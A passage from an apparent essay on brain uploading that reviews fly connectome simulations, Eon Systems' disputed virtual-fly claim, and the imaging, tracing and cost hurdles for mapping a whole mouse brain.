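OpenWorm had not succeeded, but the main difference is that its volunteers had to use whatever data other laboratories had published, while Boyden and Körding want to collect the missing data for this purpose. Their project is still a proposal. Because it would pool data from many animals, it would first produce a model of a typical worm. To upload one worm with its own memories, researchers would have to apply the rules learned from the pooled data to a scan of that worm.

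### What the fly's wiring predicts

Models of the fly have made better predictions from wiring alone than models of the worm, even though the fly has about 450 times as many neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult female fly's brain. It has 139,255 neurons and over 50 million synaptic connections, according to Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet*. The images used to map the brain don't record which transmitter a synapse uses, but Eckstein and colleagues (2024) trained software to infer it from the synapse's appearance. The software was right for about 94% of the neurons whose transmitter was already known.

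In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu and colleagues (2024) ran a version of this connectome with more than 125,000 neurons. All of them were identical leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the simple point neurons described earlier. The model sets the effect of neuron i on neuron j as

wᵢⱼ = sᵢ · nᵢⱼ · w₀,

where nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from i to j, sᵢ is +1 if neuron i's transmitter excites other cells and −1 if it inhibits them, and w₀ is a constant that is the same throughout the brain. The general properties of the neurons, such as their threshold, came from earlier studies. The team tuned only w₀, settling on 0.275 millivolts, which gave a sensible response in a feeding motor neuron when they stimulated the neurons that taste sugar.

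They then used the model to predict which other neurons respond to sugar and which ones a fly needs in order to start feeding, and the predictions agreed well with experiments on living flies. They also stimulated neurons in the simulation to find those that should make the fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. To test these predictions, they activated the same neurons with light in real flies. The model correctly predicted how several tastes interact, for example that bitterness suppresses the response to sugar. When the team stimulated the model's touch-sensitive antennal neurons, activity spread to a small set of neurons already known to make flies groom their antennae.

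This is the best evidence that much about behaviour can be predicted from wiring alone, because one tuned constant could not have encoded all those correct predictions. However, the model's neurons are silent until stimulated, and the model does not include hunger. A fly that has just eaten may ignore sugar that a starving fly would drink, but the model would predict the same response from both.

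The fly and worm studies tested different things, so their results don't establish that wiring predicts activity in flies but not in worms. Shiu and colleagues studied fly pathways with a clear start and finish, such as the one from sugar on the tongue to a movement of the proboscis. Randi and colleagues tested every pair of worm neurons they could reach, including many that biologists would not have picked as likely pathways. Flies also have many neuropeptides, so a similar survey of a fly brain might find just as many signals that don't appear in the connectome.

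### Training what the scan leaves out

Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) handled the unknown properties of neurons differently in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They modelled 64 types of cell in the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion, about 45,000 neurons with 1.5 million connections. They took the connections from anatomy but treated as unknowns how quickly each type of neuron reacts, how active it is at rest, and how strongly it affects each of the other types. Neurons of the same type shared the same values, which left only 734 unknowns.

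The team then trained the model to work out how things were moving in video clips, using standard methods for training artificial neural networks. They never showed it recordings from a fly's neurons. They repeated the training 50 times from different starting values and compared the models' predictions with 26 published studies of real neurons. The predictions agreed with the measurements, including which cells respond to light, which to darkness, and which prefer motion in a particular direction. The versions that were better at the task tended to match the fly better.

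The method works because the wiring and the task together leave few ways for the circuit to operate. But it requires knowing what the circuit is for. Decades of research had already shown that these cells detect motion. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that the model doesn't describe a specific fly, because the team built it from a circuit template that repeats across the eye.

Someone uploading a mouse could use the same method for abilities that all mice share, such as feeling a wall with their whiskers. But they could not train the upload to find the water in the test maze, because the maze protocol prevents them from knowing the goal.

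### Eon's virtual fly

Eon Systems, the San Francisco company behind the virtual fly mentioned earlier, wants to emulate human brains. Its March 2026 video shows the fly walking to a piece of banana, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), Andregg, the company's chief executive, called the fly "a real uploaded animal". Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a more cautious technical account published two days later, describes the project as joining brain and body models, most of which other researchers had already published. Shiu, who had since joined the company, was on the team.

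The program repeats a loop every 15 milliseconds of simulated time. For example, when the fly stops to clean itself:

1. Virtual dust collects on the antennae, and the program activates the touch-sensitive neurons there.
2. Activity spreads through the model that Shiu and colleagues had built from the connectome, and reaches neurons that trigger antennal grooming.
3. The program reads the activity of these descending neurons, which in a real fly carry commands from the brain down to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord.
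4. A controller in the virtual body turns the command into leg movements, the fly's surroundings and sensations change, and the loop starts again.

In the simulated fly, a neuron called oDN1 sets forward speed, two others (DNa01 and DNa02) steer, and a motor neuron called MN9 triggers feeding. The fly's body, NeuroMechFly, has 87 joints and comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. Its walking controller had learned to imitate how real flies walk.

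The connectome therefore contributes less to the video than most viewers would assume. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which recruit one another, and Eon used only a few of them. According to Preserving Hope, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the descending neurons' commands into steps, and Eon's model contains none of them. The video also shows activity in the visual system, generated by Lappalainen's model, but Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely affects what the simulated fly does. The team set by hand how strongly a stimulus activates the sensory neurons and how much a descending neuron changes the simulated fly's speed or direction.

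The model also lacks most of what distinguishes one fly from another or changes a fly from one hour to the next. It has no plasticity or hormones, and little that could represent hunger or arousal. Andregg acknowledged that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories. For an upload, the more serious gap is that nobody knew of a memory in the original fly that they could test for in the copy. Different parts of the virtual fly are also based on different flies.

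#### How accurate is it?

Andregg claimed that the fly had "91% behavior accuracy" but gave no definition. In The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026), Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said that Eon's technical account didn't explain the number either. He wanted clearly defined measures and a comparison with real flies.

Two sources give different meanings to a second figure, 95%. The announcement by Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross, reposted as Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gives it as the accuracy with which the earlier model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour. Wright, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, reports it as how well the firing of the virtual neurons matches that of a real fly's neurons. The second meaning would be a much stronger claim, but nobody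 could have checked it for the whole brain, because nobody has recorded every neuron in a fly's brain spike by spike. None of these figures measures how closely the fly in the video behaves like a living one.

#### The objections and Eon's replies

The most common complaint, made by the Carboncopies Foundation, is that the body could already walk and groom. Preserving Hope notes that a short script telling the fly to groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce almost the same video without any connectome. The connectome may still be producing realistic internal activity, but the video cannot show this.

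Biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her colleagues at the University of Washington demonstrated a related problem two weeks after Eon's announcement. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how they connected a model of the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body through an artificial network, which they trained by reinforcement learning to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The virtual body walked like a fly, even though worms have no legs.

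Training could make almost any brain model look successful. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told The Transmitter that researchers should also try a randomly connected brain and see whether it produces the same behaviour. His warning applies most directly to models that learn their movements. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the fly's wiring as the structure of a controller and trained it by reinforcement learning to move a simulated fly, with stable results on several tasks. The controller may be useful in robotics, but its success at walking alone does not show that the fly's wiring was responsible.

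It is less clear how far the warning applies to Eon. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join its components. Eon describes body controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand, and Wissner-Gross denied that the fly was a reinforcement learning policy. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, says that without more published detail, nobody can tell whether Eon's model is more accurate than a random network. Neither answer would undermine the 2024 results of Shiu and colleagues, because they compared their predictions with real neurons and didn't train the model to behave.

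The model includes neurotransmitters and connection strengths in a crude form. It uses an inferred transmitter for each neuron and the number of synapses as a measure of strength, but no direct measurements of how strong the connections are. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University overstated the problem when he told The Verge that the model lacked both neurotransmitters and connection strengths.

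Hayworth, who had been advising Eon, said he had privately urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. He later accused Eon of trying to steal a victory from whoever eventually does upload a fly, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

Andregg stood by the claim when The Verge asked him about the criticism. He conceded that the fly was not a perfect replica, but argued that uploading comes in levels and that this was a minimal version. Preserving Hope replies that by this definition the model Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 was already a partial upload, as is any model that uses anatomical wiring. Shiu was more modest, telling The Transmitter that it was fair to say Eon had not made a full copy of a fly, and that he might prefer to call the result a digital twin or an embodied model.

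In its technical account, Eon also states that the results don't prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does. That seems to leave little support for the upload claim, though the loop is useful engineering that others can improve.

### The male fly and its video games

One of those improvements is now possible. In September 2026, *Cell* published *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), which presents a connectome of a male fly's entire central nervous system. Its preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), reports 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) report about 125 million synaptic connections and call the connectome the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. Both work at Google Research, which made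 the map with the Janelia Research Campus and other partners.

The map includes the nerve cord that Eon's model lacked, so modellers can follow a signal from the eye to the neurons that drive the muscles. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* provides a similar map of a female fly. With these maps, a modeller could replace a trained walking controller with the fly's own walking circuits, but would still have to model the muscles and leg sensors separately.

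Having several maps also helps researchers tell which differences between brains come from experience and which come from sex, genes or chance during growth. This matters for uploads, and one map can't show it. Infobae's *Google creó el mapa del cerebro de una mosca* (2026) reports that the team found 262 cell types that exist in only one sex and 114 that both sexes have but connect differently. Januszewski and Jain expect comparisons of the remaining, similar parts to show how much individuals vary. To find a memory, researchers would also need maps of flies that they knew had learned different things.

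Within days of the publication, hobbyists had connected the map to video games. Alex Wormuth, a software engineer in Tulsa, used it to play the 1990s shooting game Doom. His program turns the brightness and colour of each frame into stimulation of the fly's light-sensitive cells, 3,335 for brightness and 811 for colour. The signals then spread through a simulation of all the neurons, and the program converts the activity of certain cells into turning, moving and shooting. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* (2026) points out that the developers chose which cells gave which command, and that the commands don't correspond to how a fly controls its body.

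Unlike Eon's fly, Wormuth's can change some of its synapses. When the character is hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons called PPL101. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that this alters the strength of almost 4,200 connections onto one neuron in the mushroom body, a region where flies store learned associations. Real flies learn in roughly this way to avoid a smell that comes with an electric shock. Business Standard's *From dancing to playing poker* (2026) instead describes the signal as a reward for killing an enemy, so Wormuth may have changed the design or one of the reports may be wrong.

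In either version, the fly doesn't seem to have learned the game. Wormuth has said there is no evidence that it learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his tests of simple conditioning. Infobae reported that the character was still dying after thousands of rounds. In another project, by Jessica Paquette, the model made Super Mario jump into a wall again and again. Mark Unthank, a software developer, did get a simulated fly to park a car after hundreds of failed attempts. But he said in a New York Times report, republished by Business Standard, that the aim of such projects was to find the dumbest thing a fly could be made to do.

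These projects were mostly jokes, so it would be unfair to judge them as failed science. They show that running a fly-sized model is no longer difficult. PlayGround.ru reports that a version that flies in Minecraft needs only a computer with at least eight processor cores. The projects also show that anyone can easily attach a real connectome to a task unrelated to the animal, so a working demonstration is poor evidence of an emulation.

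### From a fly's reflexes to a mouse's maze

The models differ most in what their builders had to add to the wiring:

| Model | Measured | Assumed | Tuned, trained or set by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | Wiring, cell shapes, recordings from a few cell types | Other neurons resemble the recorded ones | Synaptic weights and the link to the muscles |
| Shiu and colleagues' fly brain | Wiring and synapse counts | All neurons are alike, and strength follows the number of synapses | One constant for the whole brain |
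| Lappalainen and colleagues' visual system | Wiring of 64 cell types | Neurons of one type are alike, and the circuit detects motion | 734 values |
| Eon's fly | The same wiring as Shiu and colleagues, and a scanned body | A few descending neurons can stand for all of them | Walking controller, and links between brain and body |
| Brunton's worm-fly hybrid | Worm wiring and a fly's body | A worm's motor neurons can drive a fly's legs | The network between brain and legs |
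| Wormuth's Doom fly | Wiring of the male fly | Certain cells stand for game commands | Links to the game, and some synapses during play |

None of these teams started with an animal that had a known memory, so none could show that a memory survived copying. The nearest recent work may be a 2026 elephantnose fish study that Januszewski and Jain contributed to. It combined a connectome of part of the hindbrain with other data to explain how the circuit learns to predict sensations, which is different from reading what one fish had learned.

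The strongest result for the mouse is still that of Shiu and colleagues. A fly's response to sugar is short and inborn, and probably uses much the same wiring in every fly, so the model could have been built from almost any fly's brain. A mouse's route to the water is learned, so the upload would need to copy the brain of the mouse that learned it. The upload would also have to make six turns in a row, each of which changes what it feels next, rather than produce one response to one stimulus.

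The fly model estimated the strength of connections by counting synapses, without measuring their size, and this may also work less well in a mouse. Important partner neurons in the fly's brain often share dozens of synapses, so the count is a reasonable guide to strength. Two connected neurons in a mouse's cortex usually share only a few, and the size of each one matters more. A mouse model would therefore need the measurements of synapse size discussed earlier.

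A fly version of the maze test would be a sensible next step and much cheaper than the mouse version. Researchers could teach one fly to avoid the smell of bananas and another to avoid the smell of vinegar, map both brains, and have someone who doesn't know which fly is which test which smell each model avoids. As with the T-maze, six flies would have to succeed to match one mouse in the labyrinth. The test might well fail, because this kind of learning in the mushroom body seems to work largely by reducing how much transmitter existing synapses release. If the number of synapses stays the same, a model that only counts them would miss the memory even if the map were perfect.

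## Preserving, imaging and tracing a whole mouse brain

The fly models run on finished maps that anyone can download. Nobody has made such a map of a mouse brain, and an upload needs a map of the same mouse that learned the maze. The team would have to preserve that mouse's brain, image all of it finely enough to see every synapse, and trace about 70 million neurons through the images. They can correct tracing mistakes by going back to the images, but mistakes in preparing or cutting the tissue are permanent.

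The best evidence on how well these steps work in a mouse comes from MICrONS, a consortium that mapped about a cubic millimetre of visual cortex containing roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes the work from the living animal to the finished map.

### Preserving the brain

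Technicians usually preserve a mouse's brain by pumping fixative through its blood vessels while the mouse is under deep anaesthesia. The fixative links proteins together, which holds the structure of the cells in place. It also ends all electrical activity, but this should not matter, since patients whose brains lose electrical activity during cooling keep their old memories. Many small molecules wash out later, so the modellers would have to choose the levels of neuromodulators themselves.

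A blocked blood vessel is more dangerous. The tissue it supplies gets neither oxygen nor fixative, so its cells swell and their membranes start to break down, which makes the outlines of axons and synapses hard to follow under the microscope. Such damage in the hippocampus or striatum could erase the memory of the maze. But severe damage is easy to see, and training a mouse costs very little compared with scanning one. The team could train several mice, preserve them all, and scan the best-preserved brain, as long as whoever chooses it doesn't know where the mice found water.

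Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues (2025) note in *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* that even good fixation does not preserve the exact shape of the space between cells. Neuromodulators spread through that space, so modellers may need measurements from living tissue to work out how far they travel. Shrinkage can also distort the synaptic weights that modellers infer from synapse size. One correction factor is enough if every synapse shrinks by the same proportion, but if one patch of tissue shrinks more than another, its synapses will look weaker, and modellers may not be able to tell from the images alone whether learning or the fixative made them small.

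### Cutting the brain into sections

Electron microscopes resolve details a few nanometres across, but only in very thin slices. For the cubic millimetre, a machine cut the tissue into 27,972 sections, each about 40 nanometres thick. The cutting took 12 days, and people watched the machine in shifts around the clock, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several sections in a row. Five automated microscopes then spent about six months imaging 26,652 of the sections.

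Losing a single section does little harm, because a typical synapse is a few hundred nanometres across and appears in several sections. Losing several consecutive sections is much worse, because a thin axon can bend by more than its own width across the gap, and then nobody can match the axons on the two sides. For their map, Bae and colleagues chose a 0.8-millimetre-thick part of the block that had lost only about 0.1% of its sections, no two of them consecutive.

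An uploader needs the whole brain, not just the best part. A mouse's brain is more than a centimetre long, so it would make at least 250,000 sections of this thickness. If 0.1% of them went missing at random, the team would lose 250 sections, with a little over a one in five chance that at least two were neighbours. But losses are unlikely to be random, since a damaged knife can ruin many sections in a row. Even in the cubic millimetre, the technicians had to retrim the block and change the knife partway through. This split the data into two parts, which line up well enough for people to trace neurons across the boundary by hand.

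Losing a long run of consecutive sections through the hippocampus would break every axon that crossed the gap, and could destroy the memory even if the rest of the scan were perfect. The team could reduce this risk by practising on the brains of untrained mice until they rarely lost sections.

Electron microscopy shows membranes, synapses and synapse sizes very well, but it shows little chemistry. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, it largely misses which transmitter a neuron uses, which receptors a synapse has, where the ion channels are, and the proteins that distinguish types of cell. Software can infer some of this from the images, as it did for transmitters in the fly. If a memory depends partly on how excitable each neuron is, an electron microscope could image every synapse perfectly and still miss part of that memory.

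### Swelling the brain instead

Expansion microscopy avoids this limit by enlarging the tissue. In Tavakoli and colleagues' version, called LICONN (light-microscopy-based connectomics), they pump a fixative containing acrylamide, a gel ingredient, through the mouse's blood vessels. They then slice the brain, form a gel throughout the tissue and anchor the cells' proteins to it. Heat and chemicals break the connections that hold the tissue together, so the gel can swell about fourfold in each direction. A second gel keeps the tissue from shrinking while a third forms and expands it to about 16 times its original length, width and height. Finally, a dye that binds to proteins of all kinds makes all the cells visible.

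After this treatment, an ordinary type of light microscope can resolve details that were originally about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth. Researchers can also label particular proteins with colours and see them in the same tissue as the wiring. For an upload, labels for ion channels could indicate how readily a neuron fires, and labels for neuropeptide receptors could reveal some of the kinds of signals that the worm's wiring did not show. Each label needs an antibody that still recognises its target protein after the treatment.

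To test whether people could follow axons in these images, Tavakoli and colleagues used mice in which a few neurons made a green fluorescent protein, whose signal showed the true path of each labelled axon. Two people who could not see this signal traced 37 stretches of axon, totalling 0.88 millimetres, and made a mistake in one. In a similar test on dendrites, they found 259 of 289 spines.

That is about one error per millimetre of axon, though an estimate based on a single error is very uncertain. At that rate, a tracing of the longest excitatory axon in the MICrONS sample, which measures 18.9 millimetres, would contain about 20 errors.

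Expansion can also distort estimates of synaptic weights. In four trials the tissue swelled by a factor of 15.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7. That is a difference of 11% in length, which changes a synapse's apparent volume by about a third. This would be harmless if the whole brain swelled equally, because synapses would keep their relative sizes. But if the hippocampus swelled more than the striatum, the upload might rely too much on its memory of places and too little on its habits. Researchers could check for uneven swelling by comparing the distances between landmarks, such as blood vessels, before and after expansion.

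The larger difficulty is scale. The main LICONN sample measured 396 × 109 × 22 micrometres before expansion, about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. A whole mouse brain expanded by the same factor would fill almost two litres. Technicians would have to process it in many pieces and match the axons across every cut, which nobody has yet done for a whole mouse brain.

### How long the imaging would take

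Suppose the brain's volume is 500 cubic millimetres, slightly more than the real figure, and the team images it in voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, that are 10 nanometres on each side. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ such voxels, so the brain contains 5 × 10¹⁷. A fast electron microscope that recorded 200 million voxels a second without stopping would need

5 × 10¹⁷ / (2 × 10⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds,

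or about 80 years. Twenty microscopes could therefore finish in four. Some online discussion words this figure as a completed scan of a mouse brain, but it is only a calculation.

The speed is also optimistic compared with the imaging of the cubic millimetre, in which five microscopes produced 2 petabytes in half a year. At one byte per voxel, each microscope averaged about 25 million voxels a second, including idle time. At that rate, and at the finer resolution of about 4 nanometres that Bae and colleagues used within each section, imaging a whole brain would take more than a thousand microscope-years.

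LICONN's main sample took 6.5 hours to image. Imaging 500 cubic millimetres, or about 500,000 such samples, would take one microscope 3.25 million hours, or about 370 years. The microscope recorded only 17 million voxels a second, but its voxels were more than twice as large, which partly makes up for the slower rate.

| | Electron microscopy | LICONN |
|---|---|---|
| Voxel size | 10 × 10 × 10 nm | 9.7 × 9.7 × 25.9 nm |
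| Voxels per second | 200 million (assumed) | 17 million (achieved) |
| Microscope-years for 500 mm³ | about 80 | about 370 |
| Mouse tissue imaged in the work described here | about 1 mm³ | about 0.001 mm³ |
| Proteins | Few directly visible | Chosen proteins can be labelled |

Electron microscopy's advantage is smaller than these figures suggest. Tavakoli and colleagues did not design LICONN for whole brains, and they used a standard microscope that many laboratories already own. Faster optics could reduce the total considerably, but the 6.5 hours cover only the imaging, and further rounds of labelling would add more time.

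Storage is a serious problem with either method. At one byte each, 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels fill 500 petabytes. Marini (2024), in *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, estimates 20 to 30 petabytes for a whole mouse brain. But Google had earlier put a project covering only 2–3% of the brain at 25 petabytes, so Marini's estimate is probably for that project.

### Lining up the images

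Software has to join millions of images into one volume before anyone can follow an axon. The part of the cubic millimetre that Bae and colleagues processed consisted of about 95 million images. Software first stitched these into complete sections and roughly aligned each section with its neighbours. Neural networks then estimated how far each point had shifted from one section to the next, and corrected the shifts.

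When two sections are misaligned, an axon seems to stop at one and reappear to one side in the next. If another axon is where the first should continue, the tracing software may join the two. Most of these errors can be fixed later by realigning the same images with better software. Folds are harder to fix. The networks could correct the distortion around a large fold but not restore the tissue hidden inside it, and Bae and colleagues report that large folds were the main cause of errors in their reconstruction.

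The makers of the male fly map faced a similar problem because they had cut the fly's nervous system into slabs before imaging it. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* reports that they filled the small gaps between slabs using a generative model, software that produces plausible images. Michał Januszewski of Google Research said the model makes the tissue look seamless, which simplifies the later steps.

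Filling gaps with invented tissue is risky for a trained mouse, because the tissue can be realistic without containing any information about that particular mouse. If the gap is narrow and the axons run straight across it, the model will probably join them correctly, but a wrong join will look as convincing as a correct one. The team should therefore mark every filled region so that they know where to look if the upload fails.

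### Following the axons

Tracing software divides the volume into separate cells. Google's flood-filling networks, for example, start from one point inside a neuron and add the surrounding points that belong to the same cell. Tracing errors are either splits, where one neuron is broken into several pieces, or merges, where pieces of different neurons are joined into one object.

In the cubic millimetre, the software traced dendrites very well. When it assigned an incoming synapse to a neuron's cell body, it was right 99% of the time. It was much worse at following the thin axons of excitatory neurons. It also wrongly merged 17,753 neurons into 7,050 objects, each containing two or more whole neurons.

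Software also has to find the synapses. Bae and colleagues compared its results with 8,611 synapses that people had marked by hand. The software found about 89% of the real synapses, and about 96% of the synapses it reported were real.

Missing 11% of the synapses need not erase the memory. Suppose N equally strong synapses drive a left-turn neuron, and the software detects each one independently with probability q. After correcting for the average loss, the typical error in their combined strength is

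√((1 − q) / (qN)).

If the software detects each synapse independently with probability 0.89, the number it finds has a standard deviation of about 11% of the average for a group of ten synapses, but only about 1% for a thousand. Random misses would therefore hardly change a memory spread over many synapses. The errors would not average out if the software mainly missed small synapses, or those on the crowded boutons that may change during learning.

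Splits and merges do far more damage because each one affects many synapses. The 18.9-millimetre axon makes 2,483 outgoing synapses, so a split halfway along it could remove more than a thousand of that neuron's outputs. The neuron might be one of the relatively few place cells active at the labyrinth's third junction. A merge could be even worse, since it might join that cell to one that represents the fifth junction, making the upload act as though it were in both places.

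Merges are especially misleading where two neurons appear to share several synapses. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (Celii, Papadopoulos et al., 2025) examined 5,675 connected pairs of excitatory neurons whose activity the consortium had also recorded. Only 11 pairs shared four or more synapses, and the neurons in those pairs tended to respond more similarly than those in other pairs. Such pairs are so rare that false ones created by a few merges could outnumber the real ones.

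Tracing is the step most likely to lose the mouse's memory of the maze, because the software makes so many mistakes. It is also the step where a team has the best chance of recovering the lost information.

### Correcting the tracing

Proofreading means finding and correcting the splits and merges. By September 2024, people and software had made more than a million corrections to the larger part of the cubic millimetre. According to MICrONS, the smaller part has had no proofreading.

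Only 1,433 neurons, about 1.2% of the total, have proofread axons. For most of these, proofreaders removed the false merges but did not follow every branch to its end. In one of the main studies, they traced the complete axons and dendrites within the block for only 85 excitatory neurons. Even a complete axon does not identify all of a neuron's partners. One neuron with a fully proofread axon made 1,412 outgoing synapses, but 359 of them ended on loose fragments that nobody had yet connected to a cell body.

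Proofreading is slow because an axon typically needs 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader can make 400–600 of these a week. One axon can take from a day to two weeks. Schons says proofreading a fly neuron takes 20–30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more.

Multiplying 40 hours by 70 million neurons gives 1.4 million person-years of full-time work. This is an overestimate, since most of the mouse's neurons are very small cells in the cerebellum. But if only 15 million neurons needed 40 hours each and the rest needed none, the work would still take 300,000 person-years.

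Celii and colleagues automated part of the proofreading with rules based on what neurons look like. For example, if a dendrite suddenly changes width, or an axon doubles back sharply towards its own cell body, the software treats the spot as a probable merge and cuts off everything beyond it. This removed many false synapses from axons, but some real ones too. That loss is reasonable for a neuroscientist studying general patterns of wiring, but less acceptable for an upload, because the discarded pieces may be part of what the mouse learned.

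Google's PATHFINDER also addresses splits. It proposes ways to join fragments, and a neural network trained on thousands of verified neurons checks whether each result has realistic branches, curves and proportions. Schons reports that it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain wrote that adding synthetic neurons to the training data had made PATHFINDER faster and more accurate.

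Because PATHFINDER favors realistic shapes, it may make mistakes when a real neuron looks strange. In a sample of human cortex, Google's researchers found axons wrapped into giant knots, which Jain told Marini nobody had seen before. PATHFINDER might break up such a knot. For the maze, a more likely problem is that it would follow a typical branch instead of the real one where an image is ambiguous, making the trained mouse's wiring slightly more like an average mouse's.

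#### Giving each neuron a barcode

E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, wants to make neurons easier to tell apart. In its method, PRISM, each neuron makes its own combination of marker proteins, which works as a barcode. Researchers read the barcode by expanding the tissue and staining it with coloured antibodies. When software finds two pieces of axon on either side of a gap, it can check whether their barcodes match.

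Each marker protein is either present or absent, so 20 of them give 2²⁰ possible barcodes, or about a million. If a broken axon could continue as any of 100 nearby pieces, and all barcodes were equally common, the chance that at least one wrong piece had the right barcode would be only about 1 in 10,000. Neurons in distant parts of the brain could share a barcode without causing confusion. Real barcodes will be less reliable, because some neurons may make too little of a protein for the microscope to detect, and others may make none of the markers.

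Unlike the other improvements, this one requires preparing the mouse while it is alive, because its neurons have to make the proteins. The team should do this before training and check that the mice still learn the labyrinth at the usual speed.

E11 Bio (2024) presented a pilot study of part of a mouse hippocampus and said it expected the method to work for whole mouse brains and eventually human ones. A small sample can show that barcodes help to match fragments of neurons, but not that enough neurons throughout the brain will carry a readable barcode.

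### From one cubic millimetre to ten

*Google Research embarks on effort to map a mouse brain* (Januszewski, 2023) describes the next test of scale, a five-year, $33 million project already under way to map 10–15 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, about 2–3% of the brain. A mouse probably stores part of a route it has learned in this region. One stated aim is to find out whether the technology can scale to a whole mouse brain. Harvard University leads the project, and Google contributes computing and analysis. It is one of 11 projects in BRAIN CONNECTS, a $150 million programme of the US National Institutes of Health.

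By its original schedule, the project should finish in 2028. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain still described mapping part of the mouse brain as future work. This doesn't show that the project is late, since imaging and tracing can go on for years before anyone publishes a map.

Completing a map of the mouse hippocampus would reveal a lot about the cost of proofreading at scale, but a map of one animal would not show what a learned route looks like in the wiring.

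The project's $33 million grant for 10–15 cubic millimetres works out at $2.2–3.3 million per cubic millimetre. At that rate, a whole mouse brain of 420–460 cubic millimetres would cost roughly $0.9–1.5 billion. This estimate leaves out Google's contribution, and the grant may not pay for proofreading every neuron.

### Why the cost estimates are so far apart

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200–300 million and proofreading another $7–21 billion. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, close to the calculation above, and the project would take up to 17 years in total.

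Schons now sees a path to mapping a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. Later in the same essay, he estimates that the first mouse would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" and each further one tens of millions, assuming proofreading becomes essentially automatic. The Wellcome estimate is 70 to 210 times the $100 million figure.

| Basis of the estimate | Whole mouse brain | Per neuron, for 70 million |
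|---|---|---|
| Schons's current price for proofreading rodent neurons | $70 billion | $1,000 |
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7.2–21.3 billion | about $100–300 |
| Recent zebrafish projects | $7 billion | about $100 |
| Hippocampus grant, scaled up by volume | $0.9–1.5 billion | about $13–22 |
| Schons's lower figure | $100 million | about $1.40 |

Proofreading accounts for nearly all of the gap. If PATHFINDER makes it 80 times cheaper, its cost falls from $7–21 billion to about $90–260 million. Adding $200–300 million for imaging gives a total of $290–560 million, roughly the higher of Schons's two figures. That total depends on the 80-fold saving holding across the whole brain, including regions whose neurons look very different from those in the software's training data.

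Reaching $100 million takes more than that. Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If he means an hour of a proofreader's time, as the 80-fold saving suggests, proofreading 500 cubic millimetres would take about 7.4 million hours. About 750 people working full-time could do that in five years, but the entire $100 million would pay them only about $13 an hour, with nothing left for microscopes, staining or storage. The lower figure therefore requires both much cheaper imaging, presumably by expansion, and barcodes or better software that remove most of the remaining human work. PATHFINDER and barcodes also correct many of the same errors, so their savings can't be multiplied together.

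Nobody knows how many splits and merges an upload can have and still remember a maze the mouse had learned, so it is unclear when the tracing would be accurate enough to stop. Halving the error rate might double the cost. Researchers could start to find out how much accuracy is needed without a mouse, by adding artificial errors to a fly connectome and seeing when a model built from it stops predicting how real flies respond to sugar. That response is inborn, however, and may tolerate more errors than a learned route.

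The maze test uses a second mouse trained to a different goal, so the cost of mapping the second brain matters almost as much as the cost of mapping the first. If Schons is right that later maps will cost tens of millions of dollars because the team will already own the microscopes, the team could afford the second mouse. Under the Wellcome estimate, most of the money goes to human labour, so the second mouse would cost nearly as much as the first.

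### When a map might be ready

No funded project has promised a complete mouse connectome by a particular date. Schons says BRAIN CONNECTS aims to scan about a thirtieth of the brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Imaging and proofreading could then take several more years. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* reports that researchers expect a complete mouse map to take another 10–15 years. The Wellcome Trust's 17-year timeline, counted from 2023, would end in 2040.

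Companies may help trace a whole mouse brain. Thomas Macrina, the chief executive of Zetta AI, previously managed the computing team that reconstructed the FlyWire brain and the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. In *AI for Whole Brain Circuit Mapping*, Macrina discusses how AI is speeding up such reconstructions. Zetta AI aims to make the technology available to all researchers, but that aim does not include a date for a whole mouse brain.

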